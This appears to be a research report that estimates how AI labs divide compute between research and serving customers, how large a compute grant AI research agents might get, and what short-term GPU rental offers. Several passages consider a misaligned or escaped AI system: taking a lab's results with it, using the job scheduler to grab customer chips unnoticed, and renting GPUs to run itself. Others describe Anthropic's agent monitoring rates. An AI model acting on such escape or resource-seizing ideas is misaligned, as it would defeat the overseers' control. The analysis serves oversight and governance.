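Epoch AI based its 2024 split on reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI probably paid more than $1 billion for the research compute. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. On that assumption, research and development took $5 billion of a $6.8 billion total, or 74 percent.

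The amortization guess affects the total more than the share. Research took 69 percent of $5.8 billion without adjustment and 80 percent of $8.8 billion with a four-year schedule. The lower total would also reduce the price OpenAI seems to have paid in 2024 from about $3.60 to $3.10 per H100e-hour, which is closer to market rates but still high.

The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI considers the figures roughly right because spending $1.8 billion on inference against about $3.7 billion of revenue implies a plausible margin of around 50 percent. That margin supports the inference figure but is little evidence for the research figure. Epoch AI also couldn't tell how OpenAI distinguishes "training" from "research", so it combined the two.

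Like OpenAI's power figures, the inference figure presumably excludes Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models. Including that would lower the research share.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for the year was $16.3 billion, so research took about 55 percent and inference the remaining $7.3 billion. However, the two numbers come from different reports, and the $9 billion was a projection published in September. An error of $1.5 billion in either direction would change the research share to 46 or 64 percent.

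Leaked accounts offer some support for the total. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes OpenAI's audited 2025 statement, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. That would be a little under $17 billion, in line with the reported cloud bill. However, OpenAI also had other suppliers and may have paid Microsoft for more than compute.

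OpenAI's research share fell in 2025 because its inference spending quadrupled while its research spending rose by about 80 percent. The number of chips available for research still grew quickly. Multiplying each year's share by OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of that year gives about 285,000 H100e for research in 2024 and 960,000 in 2025.

### Anthropic's compute bill

The evidence for Anthropic is better because the main totals come from its IPO prospectus. Tom's Hardware used those totals to work out a split for the first half of 2026 and the same period a year earlier.

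| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Remainder |
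| Research share of the bill, at least | 51% | 66% | Calculated |

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between training, research and serving customers. The $5.93 billion is the total minus the cost of revenue and the estimate for free access. It is a minimum because cost of revenue may include expenses other than compute, such as customer support, and the estimate for free access is an upper limit.

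That ceiling looks somewhat high. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs were $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, and that partner fees had risen by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That leaves at most about $0.5 billion for everything else in the same cost line. If free access is counted there, research compute was at least $6.1 billion, or 68 percent of the bill.

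Some of the remainder has little to do with research. For example, Anthropic's own staff use Claude, some of them presumably for sales or legal work. All of the remainder counts as research compute here because none of it serves customers, but the amount that goes to experiments is unknown.

For 2025 as a whole, the evidence is partly second-hand. Epoch AI took a figure of $4.1 billion for training from The Information and treated it as Anthropic's research and development compute. It derived inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies that delivering the service cost the other 60 percent, or $2.7 billion. The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, about $0.5 billion less than the audited bill. Research accounted for 56 to 63 percent of that bill, depending on how much of the $0.5 billion went to research.

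Anthropic's research share therefore seems to have risen since early 2025, while OpenAI's fell between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but its cost of revenue little more than doubled.

#### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's compute bill for July to September was $9.86 billion, including $5 billion of short-term capacity. These figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

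Two assumptions give a plausible range of 49 to 68 percent for research's share of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving paying customers for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the third quarter's $17 billion of revenue would have cost about $2.5 billion to serve, or 25 percent of the compute bill. Allowing 7 percent for free users, as in the first half, leaves 68 percent for research. Alternatively, Anthropic might have spent the equivalent of all $5 billion of short-term compute on customers, paying and free, which would have left 49 percent for research.

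The lower figure understates how many chips went to research, because short-term compute costs more per chip. If Anthropic paid about what Google pays SpaceX, the $5 billion bought some 500,000 H100e for the quarter. If those chips served customers and the rest of Anthropic's estimated 1.6 to 2 million H100e went to research, research accounted for 69 to 75 percent of the chips but only half the spending. The first-half figures are less affected, assuming short-term compute made up a smaller part of the bill.

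### Final training runs and experiments

The best-known part of research compute is the final training run, which produces the version of a model that a lab releases. Final runs were a small part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimated their cost using the models OpenAI released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. It set this window one quarter later than the 2024 spending because labs usually train a model some months before releasing it.

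GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. Epoch AI estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. A run near the middle of those ranges, with 60,000 H100s for 120 days at $2, would cost $346 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely.

OpenAI's other final runs were much cheaper. Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4o is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $70 million on H100s at $2 an hour each, running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. All the final runs together cost around $480 million, or 9.6 percent of the $5 billion for research and development. The other $4.5 billion paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and rehearsals for the large runs.

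The percentage depends on the same guess about amortization. It would be 12 percent if OpenAI's research and development compute cost $4 billion, and 7 percent if it cost $7 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese AI companies. Both had disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the operations that went into each released model and converted them into money:

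cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The two companies' chips can each perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 11.2 million GPU-hours and cost about $22 million.

| Company | Research and development compute | Period | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
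| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, but that is too low because the denominator still includes the research spending on Hailuo. The period is also in some doubt, because Epoch AI gives almost the same amount, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025. If that is right, the 12-month total was larger and the share smaller. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its disclosed spending leaves out the hardware it owns.

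Another problem affects models that went through a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Chip utilization is low during this stage because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of those runs and the estimated share spent on final runs.

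Even with these errors, experiments and other development work clearly took most of the money at all three companies. Their share of the computing operations is probably smaller than their share of the spending, because chips sit idle while researchers examine results or fix failed jobs. Engineers plan final runs carefully to keep the chips busy. If final runs took 10 percent of the spending but achieved twice the utilization of everything else, they would account for about 18 percent of the operations.

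A final run can also occupy a larger share of the fleet while it lasts than the annual average indicates. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's run probably went from May to September 2024, when OpenAI's fleet was around 200,000 H100e. A run on 60,000 H100s would have used about 30 percent of that fleet, including the chips serving customers. During those months, much less than 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute would have been free for experiments.

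The 2024 percentage may not apply to later years. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found it more effective to spend compute on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. If final runs cost OpenAI no more in 2025 than in 2024, their share of its research spending fell to about 5 percent. Epoch AI expected the generation after GPT-5 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which would raise the share again.

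The split also affects how much compute an outsider needs. If most of a lab's spending goes on finding out what works, an outsider who already knows could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier would therefore use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit the prediction, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. An escaped AI system that had worked in a lab might benefit in the same way, since it could take the results of the lab's expensive experiments with it.

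### Moving chips between research and customers

These shares may not describe a fixed quantity of research compute, because the same chip could serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night. Anthropic's filing calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and CNN Chile reports that the company assigns capacity wherever it will be most productive. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that makes this possible, which took years to build and matches each job to suitable chips across several cloud companies.

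The objection is correct, but it has only a small effect on the ratio. If at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute already goes to research, giving research the whole fleet would multiply its research compute by at most 1.5. For OpenAI in 2025, the figure is about 1.8. Both are small compared with the differences between outside buyers, which can be a thousandfold or more.

A shift towards customers has no such limit. If serving customers and free users had taken twice as much of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, the research share would have fallen from 66 to about 32 percent. Labs can't add capacity quickly enough to avoid this trade-off. Anthropic usually books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so in the short run an extra chip for customers comes out of research unless the company pays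 for short-term capacity.

So far, Anthropic seems to have protected its research compute from customer demand. The company says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, yet at least two-thirds of its compute bill went to research and internal use in the first half of 2026. It could have served more customers by reassigning research chips, but evidently chose not to, at least on a large scale. In the third quarter it instead bought extra short-term capacity at high prices, and it expects its use of such capacity "to continue to increase in the near term", according to the filing as quoted by The Tribune.

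Chips moved from serving customers to research may also become less useful, because they may be too scattered for a large training run. Moving chips the other way is easier, because a big training cluster can also run many separate copies of a model.

For a misaligned AI system, the shared pool could matter more than the official split. A system with access to the software that assigns jobs might be able to use chips meant for customers as well as those meant for research. But using many of the customer chips would slow the service or make it fail, and customers would probably notice that sooner than anyone would notice a few extra experiments.

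### DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

There is no comparable split for the other three labs, and the totals for DeepMind and Meta are themselves partly guesswork.

Estimates for DeepMind conflict. Epoch AI assumes in its median estimate that about 600,000 H100e run Gemini for Google's business customers. That leaves about 975,000 for research and the consumer versions of Gemini together, so research would have at most 62 percent of DeepMind's compute. But SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training and research take 40 percent of all Google's compute, which implies nearly 1.4 million H100e for that work alone. The true figure could lie between the two, or the estimates may define DeepMind's work differently.

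Meta's lab total excludes most of the chips used to recommend posts and advertisements. It still includes the chips that run the lab's models for Meta's users, and Meta hasn't said how many of those there are.

SpaceXAI's hardware is unusually well documented, as Epoch AI notes, but the documentation shows only what the company has, not how the company uses it. Rentals to other labs complicate the count further. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that an unnamed "Customer B" paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Anthropic spent on short-term compute. Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic, though neither company's filing makes the connection. Any chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX should be included in Anthropic's total and subtracted from SpaceXAI's, or the same research compute will be counted twice.

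For these three labs, the table assumes that 50 to 75 percent of compute goes to research, roughly the range for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty in that share, not in the size of each fleet.

| Lab | Research share | Research compute at the end of 2025 | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 55% | 960,000 H100e | Reported and projected spending |
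| Anthropic | 60% | 710,000 H100e | Audited total, reported split |
| Google DeepMind | 50–75% | 790,000–1,190,000 H100e | Borrowed |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 50–75% | 500,000–750,000 H100e | Borrowed |
| SpaceXAI | 50–75% | 310,000–460,000 H100e | Borrowed |

The borrowed shares could easily be wrong. Google and Meta can offer AI to billions of existing users, which might push their research shares below 50 percent. A lab with few customers could have a research share well above 75 percent. By Epoch AI's count, Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, so about 95 percent went to research.

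## Sizing the share that could be granted to AI research systems

However much research compute a lab has, an AI system can use only the part that the lab lets it schedule. That part is its internal grant. A lab could make the grant to a single agent, to a project that runs many agents, or to a human team whose agents submit jobs through a researcher's account. Half of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e, and that serves as the ceiling for all of the grants below. (The 55 percent research share implied by OpenAI's reported spending would make it 960,000, a small difference by comparison with the others here.)

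A grant of a given size is less useful if it lasts only a week, or if the lab can reassign the chips to a more urgent job.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much their researchers use AI agents. Neither has given the size of an agent's budget for experiments, so any estimate of a grant must rely on indirect evidence.

### Running agents and running experiments

An AI research system needs compute both to run its own agents and to carry out the experiments they design:

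grant = (number of agents × average H100e per agent) + H100e for experiments

Suppose a project has 1,000 agents and a grant of 8,700 H100e. If each agent needs an average of 1 H100e, 7,700 are left for experiments. If each needs 10, the project can't run all its agents. The average depends partly on how long agents wait for results, because a waiting agent uses very little compute.

A lab could limit compute for running agents separately from compute for experiments. For example, its researchers might run as many agents as they like but still have to queue for chips to train anything. An escaped system would first have to find enough compute to run itself, and could use only what remained for experiments.

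Labs also use compute to monitor their agents. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI has estimated monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers. An escaped system wouldn't need compute for monitoring, but this would reduce the lab's advantage only slightly.

### OpenAI's figures on agent use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures agent use in dollars at API prices, the rates outside developers pay for its models. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, from November, shows how quickly that use has grown. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures for comparison.

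| Daily agent use per researcher, at API prices | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

In August, OpenAI's research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The figure has since reached 5.7, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. As Mink points out, these figures measure how long the agents run, which could differ greatly from how much useful research they do.

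The spending figures allow a rough estimate of the compute that runs OpenAI's agents. In October, half of its researchers used at least $2,400 a day and a tenth used at least $23,000, so the average was at least:

0.4 × $2,400 + 0.1 × $23,000 = $3,260

This minimum assumes that the lower half used nothing, so the true average is probably much higher. If usage followed a lognormal distribution, in which a few heavy users account for much of the total, the average would be about $11,400.

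A lab's own cost is lower than the API price. Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI spent about 50 cents in 2024. At $2 an hour, an H100e costs $48 a day. Combining these ranges gives an estimate of 10,000 to 120,000 H100e to run the agents of every 1,000 researchers.

OpenAI probably had about 4 million H100e by October, if its fleet was on course to triple during the year. If half of that went to research, the agents used by 1,000 researchers would take between 0.5 and 6 percent of its research compute. This estimate is crude, especially because API prices may be a poor guide to how much compute the agents use. But running the agents alone already seems to take a noticeable share of OpenAI's research compute.

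OpenAI's account gives much less reason to think that agents control large experiments. People still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output between January and August. Agents launch training runs, so they already schedule some experimental compute on a researcher's instructions. But according to OpenAI's November post, they succeed at launching runs without help only 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for monitoring them. A lab would take a considerable risk by giving a large budget to a system that usually needs help to start a job.

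Compute could become scarcer inside the lab as agents improve. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" for progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI's compute had also grown. If agents make code easier to write, more researchers will have experiments ready to run and compete for the same chips. A lab might respond by rationing experiments more tightly, or by letting agents choose among them if agents became better at it than people. OpenAI's staff think they still have better judgement than agents about which ideas to pursue, but one doubted this would last long.

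When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. The trade was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that many teams would move a substantial part of their compute from experiments to agents if they had to choose.

### Anthropic's figures and a limit on the agents' share

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, covers how much research the company's AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute.

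Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Claude counts as leading a task if it can do most of the work from broad instructions, under human supervision. Anthropic based the measurement on internal records such as Slack messages. A task that Claude leads might be a small code fix or a large experiment, so the 26 percent can't be converted into a share of compute.

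According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

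The figures on compute are more useful for sizing a grant. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that, of the research compute that AI agents directed, 12 percent went to safety. That figure doesn't show how much of Anthropic's research compute the agents directed.

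Together the two percentages still set an upper limit. The agents' safety work can't have used more compute than all of Anthropic's safety work, so:

agents' share of research compute × 12% ≤ 6%

Agents therefore directed at most about half of the research compute. They would have reached half only by doing all of Anthropic's safety work, which is very unlikely. If safety work used 4 percent of the compute that people directed, agents directed 25 percent of the research compute, and if it used 5 percent, they directed about 14 percent.

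These estimates are fragile because they depend on rounded figures from a single week. It is also unclear whether the compute that agents "directed" includes the compute used to run them, or how much say they had over the jobs they launched, which could range from following detailed instructions to choosing their own experiments.

Even if AI agents collectively directed a large share of research compute, each would have little. Anthropic had an estimated 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the third quarter. If half of that went to research and agents directed a quarter of the research compute, 30,000 agents would have had about 7 or 8 H100e each, roughly one server of H100s. A misaligned agent would need a much larger allocation of its own, or the cooperation of many others, to direct anything close to the agents' combined share.

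Independent evidence also suggests that agents still mainly help people. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent promise

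The best-documented case of a lab promising a share of its compute involves a team of human researchers. In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment, which would work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20 percent and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs.

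According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI also hadn't specified whether its promise meant 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year. A later New Yorker investigation, cited by Tech Brew, found that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI had an estimated 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. Twenty percent of that would have been about 20,000 H100e, 5 percent about 5,000, and 1 to 2 percent about 1,000 to 2,000. The promise applied to the compute of 2023, so as OpenAI grew, 20,000 H100e would have become little more than 1 percent of its fleet two years later.

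An announced share is weak evidence of what a team or an AI system can use, because that depends on approvals and priorities in the scheduling software, which can change quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time, because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

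Those figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the allocation before the restrictions and that about 13 percent of the total moved to other models within a week. OpenAI could presumably put together a large grant for an AI system just as fast.

### How labs could report the size of a grant

Audited records of compute use would be much better evidence than these indirect estimates. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that labs regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. He wants to make a slowdown in AI development verifiable, but the same records could show how much compute agents use.

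*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a lab could log the GPU-hours, chip type, user and purpose of each job, recording internal inference separately from research and development. The lab could then measure how much compute runs its agents and how much goes to experiments. If the log also recorded whether a person or an agent chose each job, the lab could measure how much compute it had granted to agents. In the paper's example of a public disclosure, research to improve AI capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's compute, but this figure is illustrative and doesn't divide the research between agents and experiments.

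### Four grants

The actual size of these grants is unknown, so this section compares several possible sizes. Each is a share of OpenAI's 870,000 H100e and covers both the agents and their experiments.

| Grant | H100e | For comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 870 | One person's equal share in a research staff of 1,000 | Agents launch training runs, of unknown size |
| 1% | 8,700 | About half the chips that trained Llama 3 405B | Indirect, from a human team and agent inference |
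| 10% | 87,000 | More than GPT-4.5's final run probably used | Plausible for all of a lab's agents together |
| 100% | 870,000 | All of OpenAI's research compute | None, scenario only |

The smallest grant is what an agent might get if a researcher let it use their whole allocation. This is still a lot by outside standards, since renting it at $2.35 an hour would cost about $18 million a year.

The 1 percent grant has the most support. Superalignment reportedly received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, which would be a somewhat larger share of research compute alone. A lab might therefore give a whole team an allocation of this size. The estimate for running OpenAI's agents also covers this range, although those agents work for many researchers. Neither is evidence that any lab has given an AI system 1 percent of its research compute to use as it chooses.

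Anthropic's agents together may already direct a 10 percent share, judging by the July figures. Granting that much to a single system would be a much bigger step, and there is no published evidence that any lab has done so. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher as backed by "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", which would be well over 10 percent. But it is a secondary source, and it doesn't say that the AI system would control those chips.

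The 100 percent grant represents a lab that has handed over all of its research to AI systems. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center". Even a system that capable might have to share its compute with human researchers or get approval for its largest runs. Anthropic's July figures rule out a grant of this size at Anthropic, at least for that week.

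Based on Epoch AI's interval for the size of OpenAI's fleet, the 1 percent grant would be between about 6,300 and 10,900 H100e. If the fleet triples by the end of 2026 and the shares stay the same, all four grants would also roughly triple. Both the uncertainty and the growth are small compared with the thousandfold difference between the smallest and largest grants. Where a grant falls in that range depends almost entirely on how far the lab trusts its AI systems.

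## Counting GPUs that can be rented at short notice

Outsiders can try the short-term rental market, where GPUs may be ready within minutes. SemiAnalysis counts on-demand rental, spot rental and fixed contracts of under three months as short-term. Many providers use this market to rent out capacity they haven't committed to longer contracts, although a few, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialize in short-term rental. A newcomer can therefore rent far fewer GPUs than the providers own.

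### How providers sell short-term capacity

Large clouds such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out GPUs alongside ordinary servers and storage, while neoclouds mainly rent out GPUs. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai connect customers with GPU owners. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a comparison site, covers more than 35 providers across all three categories.

A customer renting on demand opens an account, adds a payment method, chooses a GPU type and location, and requests a server. If one is free, it usually starts within minutes, and the provider charges by the hour or minute until the customer shuts it down. Providers seldom change their prices, though they cut them if too many GPUs sit idle and raise them if nearly all are in use. The price can therefore stay flat for months while the last free GPUs are rented, so a posted price doesn't guarantee that any are available. In early 2026,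 customers kept their on-demand servers even after prices rose.

Spot rental works the same way, but a job has to save its progress regularly so it can resume if the provider takes the GPUs back. Spot prices are typically 60 to 90 percent below on-demand prices, according to the technology company IntuitionLabs, but the discount depends on providers having idle GPUs. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour per GPU for Amazon's spot servers with B200s, a Blackwell chip. Ordinary B200 rental was just under $5 an hour in January, according to Silicon Data's figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?*.

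For a short fixed-term rental, the customer and the provider agree on a number of GPUs, a price, and start and end dates. Some clouds take small bookings online, but a large order usually requires a private quote. The provider has to fit the rental between longer contracts, and most large neoclouds prefer contracts of at least a year. During the shortage, they could be selective about dates as well as price.

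### What limits a single customer

A large cloud provider usually gives each account a quota that limits how many GPUs the account can run at once in a region. The quota for the most advanced GPUs may start at zero, and the provider may check a customer's identity and payment history before raising it. Until a customer passes those checks, only the GPUs within its current quota count as available to rent.

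Minimum and maximum order sizes also limit what a buyer can rent. SemiAnalysis reports that some of the largest neoclouds no longer rent out single servers, so a buyer who can afford only one eight-GPU server can't rent from them. Booking systems for short reservations often have an upper limit. If a cloud lets each customer book at most 64 eight-GPU servers, no customer can book more than 512 GPUs there, whatever their budget.

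Prepayment terms can limit the number of GPUs a buyer can rent more than the annual budget does. In the earlier example, $10 million a year paid for about 486 H100s at $2.35 an hour. If the money arrives monthly and the provider requires three months' rent in advance, the first month's $833,000 is enough for only about 162.

For any one provider, these limits combine into a simple rule:

GPUs obtainable = the smallest of (account limit, GPUs free, GPUs the buyer can pay for)

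If a provider has fewer GPUs available than its minimum order, the buyer gets nothing from that provider. The buyer can use the combined GPUs from all providers for independent experiments, but only the largest linked cluster for a large training run.

### The shortage and prices in 2026

SemiAnalysis's price index for one-year H100 contracts rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Each month SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers and takes the 25th to 75th percentile range of the prices they report. It checks this range against transaction data and the deals it arranges itself.

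The survey includes privately negotiated prices, which posted rates leave out. But its participants aren't a random sample, and a firm that helps customers find GPUs will hear a lot from customers who have trouble finding them.

SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Supply was also slow to grow. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI labs also renewed contracts for the H100s they were already renting, so those chips did not return to the market. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

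Short-term prices were somewhat higher than one-year prices. For March, SemiAnalysis lists an H100 spot index of $2.82 beside a range of $2.00 to $2.70, which is probably the one-year range because its midpoint is $2.35. SemiAnalysis' separate hourly index blends prices from clouds, marketplaces and aggregators with contract surveys, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, so it isn't directly comparable with the one-year index.

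Another price tracker, Ornn Data, shows a different pattern. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 and B200 rental prices fell to about 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter, and that H100 prices began to climb only in May. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's difficulty in finding even 64 GPUs. Ornn's data may give more weight to short rentals, whose prices could have fallen while one-year contracts became more expensive.

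The size of the later rise is also unclear. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an October analysis of Ornn's data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that H100 rental prices had risen 35 percent since January. The Russian article covers the same analysis but gives 54 percent. The 35 percent figure is more likely to be right, because the Russian article seems to present a different comparison as the rise since January. Its lowest and highest figures, 9 and 143 percent, match those Asianet Newsable gives for how far prices exceeded a standard depreciation schedule.

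By autumn, the price of renting an H100 depended on what was being measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, which stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, with advertised on-demand prices, which had a median of $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" H100 price of $2.95. EconoTimes doesn't name the indices behind the $2.74 and $2.95 figures, but both are close to Silicon Data's August price of nearly $3.

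| Date in 2026 | Price per H100-hour | Type of price | H100s that $1 million a year pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $2.35 | One-year contracts | 49 |
| March | $2.82 | Spot index | 40 |
| From 1 October | $4.50 | Nebius's on-demand price | 25 |
| 16 October | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals | 42 |
| 12–18 October | $3.53 | Median advertised on-demand price | 32 |
| 28 November | $2.95 | Implied price | 39 |

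The completed-rental index is the best of the autumn prices for estimating what a typical renter pays, because it is based on prices that customers paid. It gives more weight to large rentals, so a small customer without a contract should expect to pay closer to $3.53. The cheapest listing is misleading. GPUTable's lowest H100 price in September was $0.158 an hour, which would suggest that $10 million could rent over 7,000 H100s for a year.

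Newer chips had become more expensive relative to their speed. The implied price of a B200 in late November was $9.52 an hour. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so its price was about $4.20 per H100e-hour. A renter who could find only B200s would get about 30 percent fewer H100e for the same money than one who found H100s at $2.95. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but its implied price was $6.88, more than twice as much. The H200's price had risen 15 percent in a week and may not have lasted.

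There is less evidence on availability in the autumn. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, which would slow the supply of new servers (*NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, The New Indian Express). Small buyers may also have less bargaining power than companies with long-term supply agreements. But on 3 December, 24 of the 82 offers in one price tracker were at least 20 percent below their 90-day median. Small numbers of GPUs may have been easier to rent by then than in March, but those discounts are weak evidence about the availability of large clusters.

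### Four different counts of GPUs

A claim that a provider "has 20,000 GPUs available" could refer to the GPUs it owns, those it offers for short-term rental, those free at the moment, or those free in one linked cluster. These numbers can be far apart, as in the example of a hypothetical neocloud with 30 MW of H100s.

| Count | Hypothetical neocloud | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 20,600 | Filings that give chips or power |
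| Listed for short-term rental | 1,750 | Share of revenue from short-term customers |
| Free now | 88 | Utilization, or requests for servers |
| Free in one linked cluster | 40 | A quote or booking for a cluster |

The first count comes from dividing 30 MW by the 1,453 watts that each H100 and its supporting equipment draw. The calculation only works with power already in use. Filings may also give much larger figures for power that a company has contracted but not yet connected, and using those would overcount the GPUs.

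The second count is harder to find because providers rarely publish it. Suppose the neocloud's accounts show that 10 percent of its revenue comes from short-term customers. If those customers pay 20 percent more per hour, as the March prices suggest, they use about 8.5 percent of the GPUs:

short-term share of GPUs = 0.10 ÷ 1.2 ÷ (0.10 ÷ 1.2 + 0.90) ≈ 8.5%

That gives about 1,750 GPUs, assuming for simplicity that the short-term capacity is nearly all in use.

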